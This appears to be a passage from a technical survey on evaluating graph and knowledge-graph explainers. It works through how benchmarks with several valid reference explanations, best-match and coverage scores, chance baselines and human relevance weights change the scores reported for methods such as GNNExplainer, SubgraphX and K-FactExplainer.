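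The smaller figure, about 12,000, is more plausible as the number of distinct facts. With 2,125 people, it means about six family ties per person, while 200,000 would mean 94. The larger figure may include the triples stored inside the explanations. That would require about 16 triples per fact, for instance eight explanations of two triples each, which is possible given the number of rules. Neither source explains the difference, so it is safer to assume the smaller figure when judging how much evidence a score on this dataset provides.

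### When the decisive pattern occurs several times

One rule can match several parts of the same graph, so a complete list of rules is not yet a complete list of explanations. Many molecules, for example, contain the same chemical group more than once. In the benzene dataset that Agarwal and colleagues use, the model predicts whether a molecule contains a benzene ring, and each ring in the molecule is a separate reference explanation. In another of their datasets, the positive class requires an alkane and a carbonyl group, and each pair of the two is a reference. A molecule with two suitable alkanes and three carbonyl groups could therefore have six references.

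ShapeGGen instead merges all the houses near a node into one reference explanation. This is the right choice when the label depends on the number of houses, because the explanation must then include all of them, but a single occurrence is enough to explain a label that depends only on whether a pattern occurs.

Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025), in *B-XAIC Dataset*, merge occurrences for both kinds of label. Their benchmark has 50,000 real molecules and seven tasks. In five of them, a model has to detect boron, phosphorus, halogens (fluorine, chlorine, bromine or iodine), indole (a double ring), or any of a list of structures that tend to cause false alarms in drug screening. In the other two, it has to decide whether a molecule has more than four rings and whether it has a ring of more than six atoms. For each task, a single reference marks the atoms and bonds of every pattern detected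 in the molecule.

The halogen task is meant to test whether a model can find one of several alternative patterns, but its scoring expects the explainer to find all of them. Suppose a molecule has *m* halogen atoms, and an explainer gives one of them a weight of 1 and every other atom a weight of 0. That atom is enough for a positive label. It outranks all the atoms outside the reference, while the other halogens tie with them, so the AUROC is

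$$\frac{1 + (m-1)/2}{m} = \frac{m+1}{2m}$$

An explainer that returns a single sufficient atom scores 1 when the molecule has one halogen, 0.75 when it has two and 0.625 when it has four. Halogens make up about 6% of the atoms in the molecules concerned, and the average molecule in the dataset has about 35 atoms, so two halogens is typical and the explainer would often lose a quarter of the score. This is a smaller loss than under a benchmark with one arbitrary reference, where the score can be zero, but it still favours explainers that highlight every copy.

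In the ring-counting task, a molecule has a positive label if it has more than four rings. Merging is correct for a molecule with exactly five rings, because all five are needed, but with six rings, any five are enough. About 70% of the molecules have a negative label but only 1.5% have an empty reference, so most negative molecules have a non-empty reference even though their label depends on missing rings.

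For tasks such as boron detection, Proszewska and colleagues handle molecules without boron more carefully. No atom in such a molecule is more important than any other, so the reference is empty and the AUROC is undefined. They instead check the explainer's weights for outliers, and give a score of 1 if there are none and 0 otherwise. Few other benchmarks give an explainer credit for not singling anything out.

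They also argue that their best model, a graph isomorphism network (GIN), predicts so well that it probably relies on the right chemistry. This argument is convincing for boron, phosphorus and halogens, where GIN's F1 is above 99.9 out of 100, but weaker for large rings. Only 5.5% of molecules are positive in the large-ring task, and three of the six models have the same F1 of 91.6. A model that always predicted the negative class would get about 92 if the F1 is averaged over both classes, weighted by their size. GIN's 93.0 is barely higher, so the score alone gives little reason to think that it recognises large rings.

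Family relations raise the same issue of repeated evidence. Kumar-Singh, Polleti and colleagues (2024) used facts from Freebase in *LinkLogic* to build a benchmark for explaining predictions of who someone's parents are. They call it the first benchmark for explanations of link prediction, although the Royalty datasets are three years older. Their example is the triple (Maria Mozart, parent, Leopold Mozart). If Maria has a sibling, Wolfgang, whose parent is Leopold, then Leopold is also Maria's parent, because they define siblings as people with the same two parents. They added 4,130 sibling triples to one version of the data so that a model could learn from them directly.

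Each type of path in the benchmark has a confidence, which is 1 if it belongs to a line of reasoning that guarantees the answer and 0.5 if it does not:

| Path | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Maria has the sibling Wolfgang, whose parent is Leopold | 1 |
| Leopold has the child Wolfgang | 1 |
| Maria has the sibling Wolfgang | 1 |
| Maria has the parent Anna, whose spouse is Leopold | 0.5 |
| Maria has the parent Anna | 0.5 |
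| Leopold has the spouse Anna | 0.5 |

A seventh type, the reversed triple (Leopold, child, Maria), also has a confidence of 1, but Kumar-Singh and colleagues used it in only one experiment.

The single steps should have a confidence below 1. Leopold having a son called Wolfgang implies nothing about Maria unless she is Wolfgang's sister. Kumar-Singh and colleagues accept these steps as reasonable parts of a good explanation, but the benchmark gives each step the same confidence as the full explanation. As with the partial explanations in FrenchRoyalty-200k, a high score doesn't mean that the explainer found enough evidence for the prediction.

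Every additional sibling adds more correct paths. The benchmark doesn't require an exact match with any of them. It scores an explainer's ranked list by normalised discounted cumulative gain, a measure from document search. In its usual form, the score for the top *k* paths is

$$\text{NDCG@}k = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i / \log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i^* / \log_2(i+1)}$$

where $c_i$ is the confidence of the path at rank *i*, or 0 if the path is not in the benchmark, and $c_i^*$ is the confidence at that rank in the best possible list. Paths lower in the list count for less.

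With *k* = 1, this handles repetition well. A child with three siblings has at least three paths with a confidence of 1, and an explainer gets the full score for putting any of them first. With *k* = 3, the best possible list contains three such paths, so an explainer that returns only one scores 1 / (1 + 0.63 + 0.5) = 0.47, even though the other two are redundant.

This may have affected the published comparison. The explainer LinkLogic slightly alters the two nodes' vectors many times and fits a simple regression to find which paths track the changes in the model's score. It returned about the same number of paths regardless of how many siblings a child had. A simpler baseline, which ranks paths by how plausible they are according to the model, returned more paths when the child had more siblings. LinkLogic scored about 40% higher than the baseline at *k* = 1, but its lead shrank as *k*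 grew. Part of that narrowing could come from the credit the baseline receives for listing additional siblings.

The regression gives some evidence that these extra paths are redundant. Its fit to the model's scores was much better for children with one sibling than for children with none, but improved little with more siblings.

*FRUNI and FTREE Synthetic Knowledge Graphs for Evaluating Explainability* (Martin, Besold and Kumari, 2023) offers two synthetic graphs with adjustable size and noise, designed to test whether explainers can recognise predictions that depend on indirectly connected links. Methods that consider only the triples next to a node are weak at this. FRUNI contains relationships among university students, and FTREE contains family trees. According to Barile and colleagues, both use hand-written rules, expressed as logical clauses or Python code, and the reference explanation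 for a fact consists of the triples from which a rule generated it. Nobody rated these explanations, so their value depends on whether the rules capture the domain accurately.

Two sets of triples may satisfy the same rule for the same fact, especially in larger or denser graphs. If the generator records every match in the reference set, an explainer can get credit for either one. If it records only the match that first produced the fact, an explainer that finds the other can score zero.

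### Regularities nobody wrote down

A reference set based on written rules can contain only explanations that someone thought of, so it can miss valid ones. Royalty-30k was designed to have no ambiguity, but it misses one. It records both marriages and parents, and two people with a child in common are often married, so the triples (C, hasParent, X) and (C, hasParent, Y) are good evidence for (X, hasSpouse, Y). A model could learn to use them. The only reference for that prediction is (Y, hasSpouse, X), so an explainer that correctly returned the two parent triples would score zero.

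Models can easily learn such patterns because their training doesn't specify which rules the benchmark's makers intended. Wehner, Iliopoulou and colleagues (2024) base the explainer in *From Latent to Lucid* on this idea. They argue that embedding models encode statistical regularities, so that nodes with similar surroundings in the graph end up with similar vectors. To explain a prediction, their method finds known triples whose vectors are close to the prediction's. It then lists the patterns around these triples, finds those that best separate true triples from corrupted ones, and returns the triples near the prediction that fit them.

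One of their examples is the prediction that the virus SARS-CoV-2 enters respiratory cells through the ACE2 receptor. The explanation is an analogy with the related virus SARS-CoV-1, which uses its spike protein to bind to ACE2. SARS-CoV-2 also has a spike protein. Someone writing rules for a benchmark would probably leave this explanation out, because related viruses with spike proteins don't always use the same receptor, but the model could still rely on it.

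Programs can also mine rules from the graph. *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions* (Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an established way to find paths that support a prediction. A mined list would probably include the rule about shared children. But mined rules describe the graph, and a model may use only some of them. Kumar-Singh and colleagues object that such rules show how predictions are made in general, not why a model predicted a particular link.

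Lonardi and colleagues define explanations through the model instead of through written rules. They define a sufficient explanation as the smallest set of training triples that, when the model is retrained on them alone, leaves the prediction's rank almost unchanged. They concede that this definition is hard to apply directly, because a handful of triples is rarely enough to learn useful embeddings.

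A definition of this kind doesn't guarantee a single answer either. Lonardi and colleagues want explanations to be short and effective, but these aims can conflict. In their example, removing one triple and retraining the model moves a prediction from rank 1 to rank 16, while removing two triples moves it to rank 31. Neither explanation is better on both counts, because the shorter one has the smaller effect.

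A complete list would also require checking too many candidates, since a graph of only 100 triples has more than 10<sup>30</sup> possible subsets. Explainers therefore restrict the search, and Lonardi and colleagues note that several consider only single triples that share a node with the prediction. A reference set built this way would leave out every explanation that needs two triples, including the one for Marie's grandparent.

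## Taking the best match among the references

When a benchmark lists several valid explanations for a prediction, the simplest repair is to compare the explainer's answer with each of them and keep the highest score. For an answer *A* and a reference set $\mathcal{R}$, the best-match score is

$$\text{best}(A, \mathcal{R}) = \max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \frac{|A \cap R|}{|A \cup R|}$$

The fraction is the Jaccard score, so nothing changes when the set has only one reference.

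Halliwell and colleagues proposed this score under the name max-Jaccard and used it for link prediction on FrenchRoyalty-200k. Agarwal and colleagues proposed the same score as graph explanation accuracy (GEA) and included it in GraphXAI, their software library for testing graph explainers.

Chemistry benchmarks used this idea earlier. In *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (2018), an artificial rule decides whether a molecule counts as binding to a target. If the rule accepts either fragment A or fragment B, the benchmark computes an AUROC against each allowed combination of fragments and reports the highest. It does something similar when a molecule contains several copies of the same fragment.

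### Two chemical groups in one molecule

Agarwal and colleagues illustrate GEA with MUTAG, a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium. Either an NH<sub>2</sub> group or an NO<sub>2</sub> group can explain a positive label. The formula doesn't say what the reference set should contain when a molecule has two such groups, and the choice changes the scores. For two groups of equal size:

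| Reference set | Score for returning one group | Score for returning both |
|---|---|---|
| Each group separately | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both groups merged | 0.5 | 1 |
| Any combination | 1 | 1 |

The main GraphXAI paper is ambiguous on this point, but the same team's workshop paper, *An Explainable AI Library for Benchmarking Graph Explainers*, is clearer. In it, Agarwal, Queen and colleagues argue that a model can learn to use either group, so "any combination" can serve as a reference. Taken literally, this is the last row of the table, where a molecule with *g* groups has 2<sup>*g*</sup> − 1 references (3 for two groups and 15 for four).

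The benzene dataset in the same library follows the first row, because each ring is a separate reference. If a molecule has two separate rings and an explainer marks both, the explainer scores 0.5, although it has marked nothing irrelevant. The same behaviour can therefore score 1 on one dataset and 0.5 on another.

MUTAG's list of references may also be incomplete. Agarwal and colleagues cut the dataset from 4,337 molecules to 1,768, keeping those whose label matches the presence or absence of five kinds of chemical group. Their summary of the reference explanations names only NH<sub>2</sub> and NO<sub>2</sub>. If that summary is accurate, a molecule whose only relevant group is one of the other three has no correct reference, and taking the best match among the references doesn't fix that.

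### What a score below 1 means

In the grandparent example, a support takes one triple from {a1, a2} and one from {b1, b2}. With all four supports in the reference set, the false zero disappears:

| Answer | Enough for the prediction? | Score against {a1, b1} only | Best-match score |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a1, b1} | yes | 1 | 1 |
| {a1, b2} or {a2, b1} | yes | 1/3 | 1 |
| {a2, b2} | yes | 0 | 1 |
| {a1, a2, b1} | yes, with one triple to spare | 2/3 | 2/3 |
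| {a1, a2, b1, b2} | yes, with two to spare | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| {a1} | no | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| {a1, a2} | no | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Every support now scores 1, and nothing else does. Scores below 1 are hard to interpret. The single triple a1 and the full set of four both score 1/2, although a1 is insufficient and the full set contains every support. An insufficient answer can also score higher than a sufficient one. With three irrelevant triples added, {a1, b1} scores 2/5, less than a1 alone.

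An average of 0.5 over many predictions could come from an explainer that always finds half of a support, one that always returns twice as much as necessary, or one that is exactly right half the time. Reporting the share of answers that contain a whole reference, along with the average answer length, would distinguish these cases. The share is not enough alone because, like recall, it can be maximized by returning the whole graph.

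### Chance scores rise with the number of references

Adding a reference can never lower an answer's best-match score. It can raise it, and that applies to guesses too. Suppose the graph around the grandparent prediction has ten triples and an explainer picks two at random. There are 45 possible pairs:

| | One reference | All four references |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs equal to a reference (score 1) | 1 | 4 |
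| Other pairs that share a triple with a reference (score 1/3) | 16 | 26 |
| Pairs that share nothing (score 0) | 28 | 15 |
| Expected score | (1 + 16/3) / 45 = 0.14 | (4 + 26/3) / 45 = 0.28 |

The explainer is guessing in both cases, but its expected score doubles. For *m* references of two triples each, which together contain *u* different triples out of *n*, the expected score of a random pair is

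$$\frac{\binom{n}{2} - \binom{n-u}{2} + 2m}{3\binom{n}{2}}$$

The chance score depends on how much the references overlap as well as how many there are. In the same ten-triple graph, two references that share a triple give a chance score of 0.21, while two that share none give 0.25 because they cover more of the graph.

A score of 0.28 is thus twice the chance level for a prediction with one reference and no better than chance for one with four. Before comparing scores, one can rescale each as (score − chance) / (1 − chance), so that guessing averages 0 and a perfect answer gets 1. A raw score of 0.4 becomes 0.30 with one reference and 0.16 with four.

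The random answers should have the same length as the explainer's, because length affects the chance score. Guessing a single triple gives an expected score of 0.1 with one reference and 0.2 with four, whereas returning all ten triples gives 0.2 in both cases. When a graph is too large to count every possibility, a benchmark can estimate the chance level from a few hundred random answers.

Taking the best match also raises AUROC. With one reference, a random ranking has an expected AUROC of 0.5, which many readers take to mean that an explainer is useless. If a benchmark instead takes the highest AUROC over the four supports, a random ranking of the ten triples averages 0.73, because the highest score comes from the support that contains the higher-ranked of a1 and a2 and the higher-ranked of b1 and b2.

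This is a problem when someone compares datasets, or predicates within a dataset, but not when they compare explainers on the same predictions with answers of the same length. Halliwell and colleagues report max-Jaccard for predicates with between three and nine kinds of explanation, without a random baseline, so some of the difference between predicates may come from the reference sets.

*B-cos GNNs* (2026) still uses single-reference scoring. Its main measure is the Jaccard score of the top *k* nodes, where *k* is the number of nodes in the reference. Setting *k* this way makes the chance level easy to calculate but leaves *k* undefined when a prediction has references of different sizes. The paper also cites evaluations in which several popular explainers did no better than a random ranking of edges, despite high AUROC scores.

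### GraphXAI's results

Agarwal and colleagues tested eight explainers and included a random baseline. The table gives the average GEA on the base ShapeGGen dataset and on three molecular datasets. In the last molecular dataset, a positive molecule contains both a fluoride and a carbonyl group.

| Explainer | ShapeGGen | MUTAG | Benzene | Fluoride-carbonyl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random nodes | 0.148 | 0.044 | 0.108 | 0.087 |
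| Gradient | 0.193 | 0.022 | 0.122 | 0.132 |
| GradCAM | 0.222 | 0.085 | 0.291 | 0.005 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.194 | 0.036 | 0.205 | 0.089 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.142 | 0.049 | 0.044 | 0.091 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.102 | 0.031 | 0.129 | 0.094 |
| PGMExplainer | 0.133 | 0.042 | 0.154 | 0.078 |
| PGExplainer | 0.194 | 0.046 | 0.169 | 0.079 |
| SubgraphX | 0.324 | 0.039 | 0.371 | 0.008 |

Agarwal and colleagues' main finding is that SubgraphX performs best, with an average accuracy advantage of 146% across the ShapeGGen datasets. On the base dataset above, it scores about 92% higher than the average of the other seven explainers. Three explainers, including GNNExplainer, score worse than random nodes there. When GNNExplainer returns edges, it scores slightly better than random edges (0.152 against 0.135).

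Only the molecular datasets can test the best-match rule, since each node in ShapeGGen has a single reference. The explainers have no consistent ranking across the molecular datasets. SubgraphX is the best explainer on benzene but scores close to zero on fluoride-carbonyl, and on MUTAG only GradCAM is clearly above random.

MUTAG scores also changed a lot between the group's two papers. In the workshop paper, Agarwal and colleagues reported 0.423 for integrated gradients and 0.418 for GradCAM, against 0.081 for random. In the later paper, integrated gradients scored 0.049 and GradCAM 0.085. The workshop paper used 188 molecules and a two-layer model, while the later one used 1,768 molecules and a three-layer model. The description of the references also changed. It is unclear which of these changes mattered, but the eightfold and fivefold drops are far larger than most differences between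 explainers.

The published baseline on benzene, 0.108, looks low. An average molecule in that dataset has about 21 atoms, so an explainer's top 25% is about 5. For a molecule of that size with one six-atom ring, five random atoms have an expected score of 0.16, and more rings would raise it. Agarwal and colleagues say that they average over the whole test set. If that includes molecules without a ring, which would score zero whatever the explainer returned, those molecules would explain the gap and would also lower every other score in the column.

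Accuracy and faithfulness come apart on the same dataset. Agarwal and colleagues measure unfaithfulness by keeping only the top-ranked part of the input and checking how far the model's output moves:

$$\text{GEF} = 1 - e^{-\text{KL}(f(S)\,\|\,f(S'))}$$

Here *f(S)* is the output on the original graph, *f(S′)* is the output on the masked one, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Lower unfaithfulness is better. Integrated gradients has the lowest unfaithfulness on benzene, 0.182, and the lowest accuracy, 0.044. SubgraphX has the highest accuracy and an unfaithfulness of 0.513, the same as random nodes. Perhaps the model recognises benzene from atoms outside the ring, or perhaps masking disturbs the model in ways that favour integrated gradients, but the accuracy score can't be used to tell which.

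### What the maximum leaves out

The best-match rule accepts any valid support, even one the model did not use. If a model relies entirely on hasChild triples, the faithful answer is {a2, b2}, but an explainer that returns {a1, b1} still scores 1.

An explainer could get a perfect average without using the model. A semantic reasoner that applies the grandparent rule and returns the first match would score 1 on every such prediction, for any model, even one with random weights.

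Taking the maximum also ignores coverage, meaning how many of the valid explanations the explainer finds. An explainer that returns one support scores 1 and gets no credit for finding the other three. That is fine for someone who just wants a reason for a prediction, but it may not be for someone who wants to contest it. If they show that a1 and b1 are errors in the data and have them removed, a model that can also use a2 and b2 may still predict the same thing.

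If an explainer returned a list of answers $\mathcal{A}$, one could measure coverage by turning the maximum round and looking for the best answer to each reference:

$$\text{cover}(\mathcal{A}, \mathcal{R}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|} \sum_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \max_{A \in \mathcal{A}} \frac{|A \cap R|}{|A \cup R|}$$

In the grandparent example, returning only {a1, b1} gives 0.42, adding {a2, b2} gives 0.67, and returning all four supports gives 1. An explainer that listed every possible pair of triples would also get 1, so we would need a second score that penalises bad answers, such as the average best-match score of the listed answers.

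However, most graph explainers return a single mask, which cannot express "or". If all four triples have a weight of 1, the mask looks the same whether the model needs all of them or only one from each pair.

### An explainer for several motifs

In *Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, Huang, Shirani and Luo (2024) studied labels that are positive when a graph contains at least one of several motifs, with MUTAG as their real example. They consider it natural for an explainer to return one of the motifs in the graph, and the best-match score also rewards this when each motif is a reference.

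They prove that a large class of explainers can't do this reliably. PGExplainer, for instance, trains a small neural network to weight each edge using the vectors of its two endpoints, which depend only on the nearby part of the graph. Suppose one molecule has motif A at one end and motif B at the other, and a second molecule has only B. To return only A for the first molecule and B for the second, the explainer has to drop B in the first and keep it in the second. But B's surroundings look the same in both, so a local explainer has to treat B the same way. It either returns both motifs for the first molecule or misses B in the second.

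The proof assumes that the motifs are far apart and that the rest of the graph is random. Under those assumptions, Huang and colleagues also show that a suitable choice among several local explainers, made separately for each graph, solves the problem, and that there need be no more explainers than motifs. Their method, K-FactExplainer, trains *k* networks of the PGExplainer kind and one more network that looks at the whole graph and decides how much to trust each of them. The final weight of the edge between nodes *i* and *j* is

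$$\omega_{ij} = \sum_{t=1}^{k} p_t\, \omega_{ij}^{t}$$

where $\omega_{ij}^t$ is the weight from network *t* and $p_t$ is the trust in that network. This is an average, whereas the proof calls for a choice. The two agree only if one $p_t$ is close to 1. If two networks specialise in different motifs and get equal trust, both motifs end up with half weights.

On MUTAG, K-FactExplainer has an AUROC of 0.915, against 0.843 for PGExplainer and 0.606 for GNNExplainer. It also varies much less between runs than PGExplainer, with a standard deviation of 0.010 against 0.162. The dependence on *k* fits the theory less well:

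| *k* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC on MUTAG | 0.769 | 0.801 | 0.895 | 0.892 | 0.915 | 0.915 |

Huang and colleagues describe MUTAG as having two motifs, so two networks should be enough, but most of the gain comes with the third. Part of the gain may be unrelated to multiple motifs, because the model's node vectors lose information and combining several networks recovers some of it. Huang and colleagues tested this on BA-Community, a synthetic dataset. With vectors of length 20, raising *k* from 1 to 60 lifted the AUROC from 0.850 to 0.952. With vectors of length 80, the AUROC stayed at about 0.89. The test didn't cover MUTAG, so the two effects haven't been separated there.

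K-FactExplainer's result on BA-2motifs, another synthetic dataset, needs correcting or explaining. The main comparison reports 0.821, the best score of any method, but the breakdown by *k* never goes above 0.588, which would put K-FactExplainer behind four of the six competitors.

The scoring also conflicts with the stated aim. Huang and colleagues count every edge inside a motif as correct and every other edge as wrong, which merges all the motifs in a graph into one reference. As in the halogen task, an explainer that marks only one of two equally large motifs gets an AUROC of 0.75. The experiment therefore favors explainers that mark all the motifs, although the theory requires a single one. A best-match AUROC would have fitted the theory better.

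### Coverage across a whole class

*Certified Evaluation of Model-Level Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Saha and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) treats coverage as a separate problem, but for explanations of a class instead of a single prediction. Model-level explainers such as GNNInterpreter return a set of motifs for the class, and researchers usually judge the set by its class score, which measures how confidently the model assigns the motifs to the class. Ten near-copies of one good motif score well even if the model also recognises a second motif that the set omits.

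Their starting point is a definition of sufficiency. Replace each graph by a code *M(G)* that records which motifs the model associates with it, then ask how well the code predicts the model's score $f_c(G)$ for class *c*:

$$\text{risk} = E\left[\big(f_c(G) - E[f_c(G) \mid M(G)]\big)^2\right]$$

The average runs over the graphs that the model assigns to the class. A risk of 0 means that knowing the motifs is as good as knowing the graph, as far as the score is concerned. Nobody can observe the true associations, so Saha and Bandyopadhyay substitute distance. The model turns every graph and every motif into a vector, and a graph counts as covered if its vector lies within a radius *r* of some motif's vector. They then compute three figures:

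- Coverage is the share of the class's graphs that at least one motif covers.
- Greedy gain area (GGA) adds the motifs one at a time, always taking the one that covers the most new graphs, and averages the coverage reached after each step.
- Overlap is the number of times motifs cover a graph that another motif already covers, divided by the number of covered graphs.

Suppose half of a class's graphs contain a star and the other half contain a lollipop (a dense cluster with a tail). A star motif and a lollipop motif, each covering its own half, have a coverage of 1, a GGA of 0.75 and an overlap of 0. Two star motifs covering the same half have a coverage of 0.5, a GGA of 0.5 and an overlap of 1.

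Saha and Bandyopadhyay ran nearly this experiment. They built two classes, one of graphs with either a star or a lollipop and one of graphs with either a grid or a tree. For each class, they compared a set of motifs of one shape with a set that included both shapes. The two kinds of set had similar class scores, but the mixed sets had much higher coverage and the single-shape sets had high overlap.

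The measures also change the picture on real data. For mutagenic molecules in MUTAG, three explainers each produced ten motifs:

| Explainer | Class score | Coverage | Overlap (0 to 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGNN | 0.966 | 0.773 | 7.3 |
| GNNInterpreter | 0.987 | 0.411 | 6.6 |
| PAGE | 0.992 | 0.778 | 5.6 |

GNNInterpreter beats XGNN on class score but covers far fewer molecules, and the 0.117 margin of error on coverage is too small to explain the difference. Saha and Bandyopadhyay attribute this to motifs that are disconnected and chemically impossible. Overlap is high for all three. A value of 7.3 means the average covered molecule is close to more than eight of the ten motifs, so most of the set is redundant.

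The mathematical guarantee behind coverage is weaker than the word "certified" suggests. If *L* is the most the score can change per unit of distance between vectors, the simpler of their two bounds is

$$\text{risk} \le L^2 r^2 \cdot \text{Coverage} + \tfrac{1}{4}(1 - \text{Coverage})$$

They show that the best radius for their sharper bound is *r* = 1/(2*L*). At that radius, $L^2r^2$ equals 1/4, and the right-hand side of the simpler bound is 1/4 whatever the coverage. Any score between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, so the simpler bound guarantees nothing. The sharper bound replaces $r^2$ with the actual squared distances, and is informative when the covered graphs lie well inside the radius. With full coverage and every graph at half the radius, it gives 1/16. We can therefore infer little about risk from coverage without the distances.

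High coverage doesn't prove that the model uses a motif, either. In a test with four classes, each with its own shape, the model predicted one of the classes whenever it didn't detect the other three shapes. Saha and Bandyopadhyay confirmed this by feeding it random graphs, which it assigned to that class with high confidence. Yet a set of motifs with that class's own shape had much higher coverage than a set of random graphs. The class's graphs contain the shape, so their vectors lie near the motifs' vectors, even though the shape doesn't trigger the prediction.

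This coverage also differs from the coverage that the best-match score leaves out. In the experiment with mixed classes, no graph contains both shapes, and a graph counts as covered once one motif is near it. A set of motifs could cover every grandparent prediction in a dataset through hasParent triples alone, without showing that the hasChild triples would also have been enough.

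## Weighting the references by what people find intuitive

The best-match score counts every reference equally, so an explainer that matches one exactly scores 1, even if most people would find that explanation odd or hard to follow. Halliwell and colleagues worry that practitioners would take such a score to mean that the explanation is high-quality. They therefore give each reference a relevance weight from 0 to 1 that measures how good it is.

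In the family example, "A's parent is P, and P's parent is C" is an obvious reason to call C a grandparent. "C has a child P, and P has a child A" is just as valid, but it starts with C, which is backwards for someone who asked about A. Relevance weights can give an explainer a higher score for the version that people find natural.

The weights come from a survey of 42 people of 11 nationalities, some of whom had a background in computer science. For each predicate, they scored every kind of explanation in FrenchRoyalty-200k by how intuitive it was. Halliwell and colleagues averaged the scores for each kind, normalised the averages to a range from 0 to 1 and rounded them to the nearest tenth. The six predicates have 41 kinds of explanation in total, so all the weights in the benchmark come from these 41 averages.

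The effect of the normalisation depends on the method used, which the published summaries don't specify. Suppose people rated the explanations from 1 to 5, and the averages ran from 2 to 4.5. Dividing by 5 gives weights between 0.4 and 0.9. Rescaling the averages to run from 0 to 1 instead gives the lowest-rated explanation a weight of 0. An explainer that returned exactly that explanation would then score zero, which is the problem that multiple references were supposed to solve.

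### From documents to explanations

The scoring comes from document search. Kekäläinen and Järvelin (2002), in *Using graded relevance assessments in IR evaluation*, argued that a search system should get credit for finding highly relevant documents, because users face more results than they can read. Ordinary precision and recall treat a barely relevant document and an excellent one alike. The generalized versions replace the yes-or-no judgement with a rating *r(d)* between 0 and 1 for each document *d*:

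$$gP = \frac{\sum_{d \in L} r(d)}{|L|}, \qquad gR = \frac{\sum_{d \in L} r(d)}{\sum_{d \in D} r(d)}$$

Here *L* is the set of documents the system returns and *D* is the whole collection. Suppose the collection has three relevant documents, rated 1, 0.6 and 0.4, and a system returns the one rated 0.6 along with an irrelevant one. Its generalized precision and recall are both 0.6/2 = 0.3, while its ordinary precision and recall are 0.5 and 0.33. If every rating is either 0 or 1, the generalized and ordinary measures are equal.

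These formulas don't carry over directly to explanations, because people rated whole explanations but an explainer can return part of one. Also, if each reference counted as a document, an explainer would have to find all of them to get perfect recall. In the family example, with four equally rated supports, an explainer that exactly matched one support would get a recall of only 1/4.

Other researchers have changed the formulas to suit their own tasks. *Evaluating Relevant in Context* (Kamps, Lalmas and Pehcevski) uses graded precision to evaluate searches that return passages within articles, but leaves recall ungraded. *Does generative AI supersede supervised XMLC?* (2026), a study of automatic subject indexing, counts every label in its reference data as fully correct and uses ratings only to give partial credit for other suggestions. The term "generalized precision" can therefore refer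 to different formulas.

The published summaries describe Halliwell and colleagues' adaptation only in words, so its exact form is unconfirmed. A simple possibility is to multiply the ordinary scores by the weight $w_R$ of the reference *R* that the answer *A* is compared with:

$$gP = w_R\,\frac{|A \cap R|}{|A|}, \qquad gR = w_R\,\frac{|A \cap R|}{|R|}$$

Gandon and colleagues define generalized F1 as the harmonic mean of generalized precision and recall. Since both contain the factor $w_R$, generalized F1 is then the weight times the ordinary F1. With several references, one can compute it for each and keep the highest:

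$$gF1(A) = \max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; w_R \cdot F1(A, R)$$

### A faithful answer that scores 0.4

The following example applies this formula to invented ratings, not ratings from the benchmark. Suppose people rate {a1, b1}, the two hasParent triples, at 1.0, each of the two mixed supports at 0.6, and {a2, b2}, the two hasChild triples, at 0.4. Suppose also that the model relies on {a2, b2}.

| Answer | Description | Best-match score | Generalized F1 |
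|---|---|---|---|
| {a1, b1} | the explanation people like most | 1 | 1 |
| {a1} | half of that explanation | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| {a1, x} | half of it and an irrelevant triple x | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| {a2, b2} | the triples the model relies on | 1 | 0.40 |

Unlike the best-match score, the weighted score separates {a1, b1} from {a2, b2}, but it ranks {a2, b2}, the faithful answer, lower. It even ranks {a2, b2} below {a1, x}, which is neither faithful nor enough to establish that C is a grandparent. In general, an exact match with a reference of weight *w* scores lower than any answer whose ordinary F1 against a reference of weight 1 is above *w*.

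An explainer that always returned exactly what the model used would score 1 for a model that relied on the hasParent triples and 0.4 for one that relied on the hasChild triples. An explainer that always returned {a1, b1} would score 1 for both models, so a developer tuning an explainer to do well on this benchmark would have a reason to make it less faithful.

### Results on FrenchRoyalty-200k

Halliwell and colleagues trained one RGCN on all six predicates and ran GNNExplainer and ExplaiNE on it. The model had an accuracy of 0.81, so it was wrong about almost one triple in five. They then broke the results down by predicate:

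| Predicate | Kinds of explanation | Model accuracy | F1, GNNExplainer | F1, ExplaiNE | Max-Jaccard, GNNExplainer | Max-Jaccard, ExplaiNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hasSpouse | 3 | 0.786 | 0.083 | 0.165 | 0.066 | 0.133 |
| hasGrandparent | 6 | 0.822 | 0.129 | 0.177 | 0.102 | 0.145 |
| hasBrother | 7 | 0.878 | 0.180 | 0.253 | 0.200 | 0.270 |
| hasSister | 7 | 0.826 | 0.126 | 0.200 | 0.151 | 0.237 |
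| hasChild | 9 | 0.804 | 0.114 | 0.180 | 0.125 | 0.187 |
| hasParent | 9 | 0.800 | 0.095 | 0.195 | 0.120 | 0.225 |
| All | 41 | 0.810 | 0.114 | 0.182 | 0.110 | 0.174 |

F1 is the generalized version. ExplaiNE does better than the other explainer on every predicate and measure. Its lead in F1 ranges from 37% on hasGrandparent to about 100% on hasSpouse and hasParent. Both explainers do best on hasBrother, but the highest score there is only 0.27.

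Some of these scores may be close to chance. By Barile and colleagues' count of the dataset, each person appears in about 12 triples on average, so about 21 triples besides the prediction involve at least one of its two people. If the references for a grandparent prediction were the four supports of the family example, picking two of those 21 triples at random would give an expected max-Jaccard of about 0.13. On hasGrandparent, GNNExplainer scores 0.102 and ExplaiNE scores 0.145. The chance level of 0.13 is a rough estimate, and it would be lower if the explainers chose from a larger part of the graph.

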